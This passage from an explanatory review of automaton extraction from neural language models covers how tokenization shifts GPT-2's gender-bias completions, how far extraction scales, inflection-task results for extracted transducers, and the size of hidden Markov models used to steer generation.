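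Another experiment shows how much such an automaton can depend on the set-up. The guide let GPT-2 complete "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten subjects, and the researchers kept the two most likely. When the program put a space before each word, "medicine" was a single token and the most likely subject for both sentences, with a probability of 0.57 for the man and 0.65 for the woman. Without the space, "medicine" became three tokens, and art was the most likely subject, with probabilities of 0.72 for the man and 0.80 for the woman. An automaton extracted from a guided model thus describes the model together with the guide, the way the program splits text into tokens, and the rule for choosing among them. Changing a technical setting could therefore lead to different conclusions about gender bias.

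### The scale reached by 2026

GPT-2 is the largest network in these studies, and the automaton matched it closely only when the guide allowed ten digits. The match was rough when the guide allowed 994 tokens. Without a guide, extraction from transformers worked for small models, with vectors of at most 32 numbers, trained on languages with one or two symbols. For recurrent networks, the bracket experiment used 28 symbols, and the attempt with 60 symbols mostly failed.

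*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* designs its networks for extraction and applies the method to real words. It uses simple recurrent networks, because gated designs such as the LSTM make extraction harder, and penalises large weights so that the states form clearer groups. On the task of inflecting words in a range of languages, the extracted automata produced the right form for between 38% and 99% of new words. These figures measure whether the words are correct, not whether the automata agree with the networks.

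Researchers have also trained probabilistic automata to imitate large language models in order to steer what the models write. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses hidden Markov models, in which the next state is random. A hidden Markov model with h states and a vocabulary of V tokens has h² + hV + h probabilities. With 1,000 states and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million, nearly all of them giving the chance of each token in each state. A program can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a sentence is to contain a required word, but there are too many for a person to read as an explanation.
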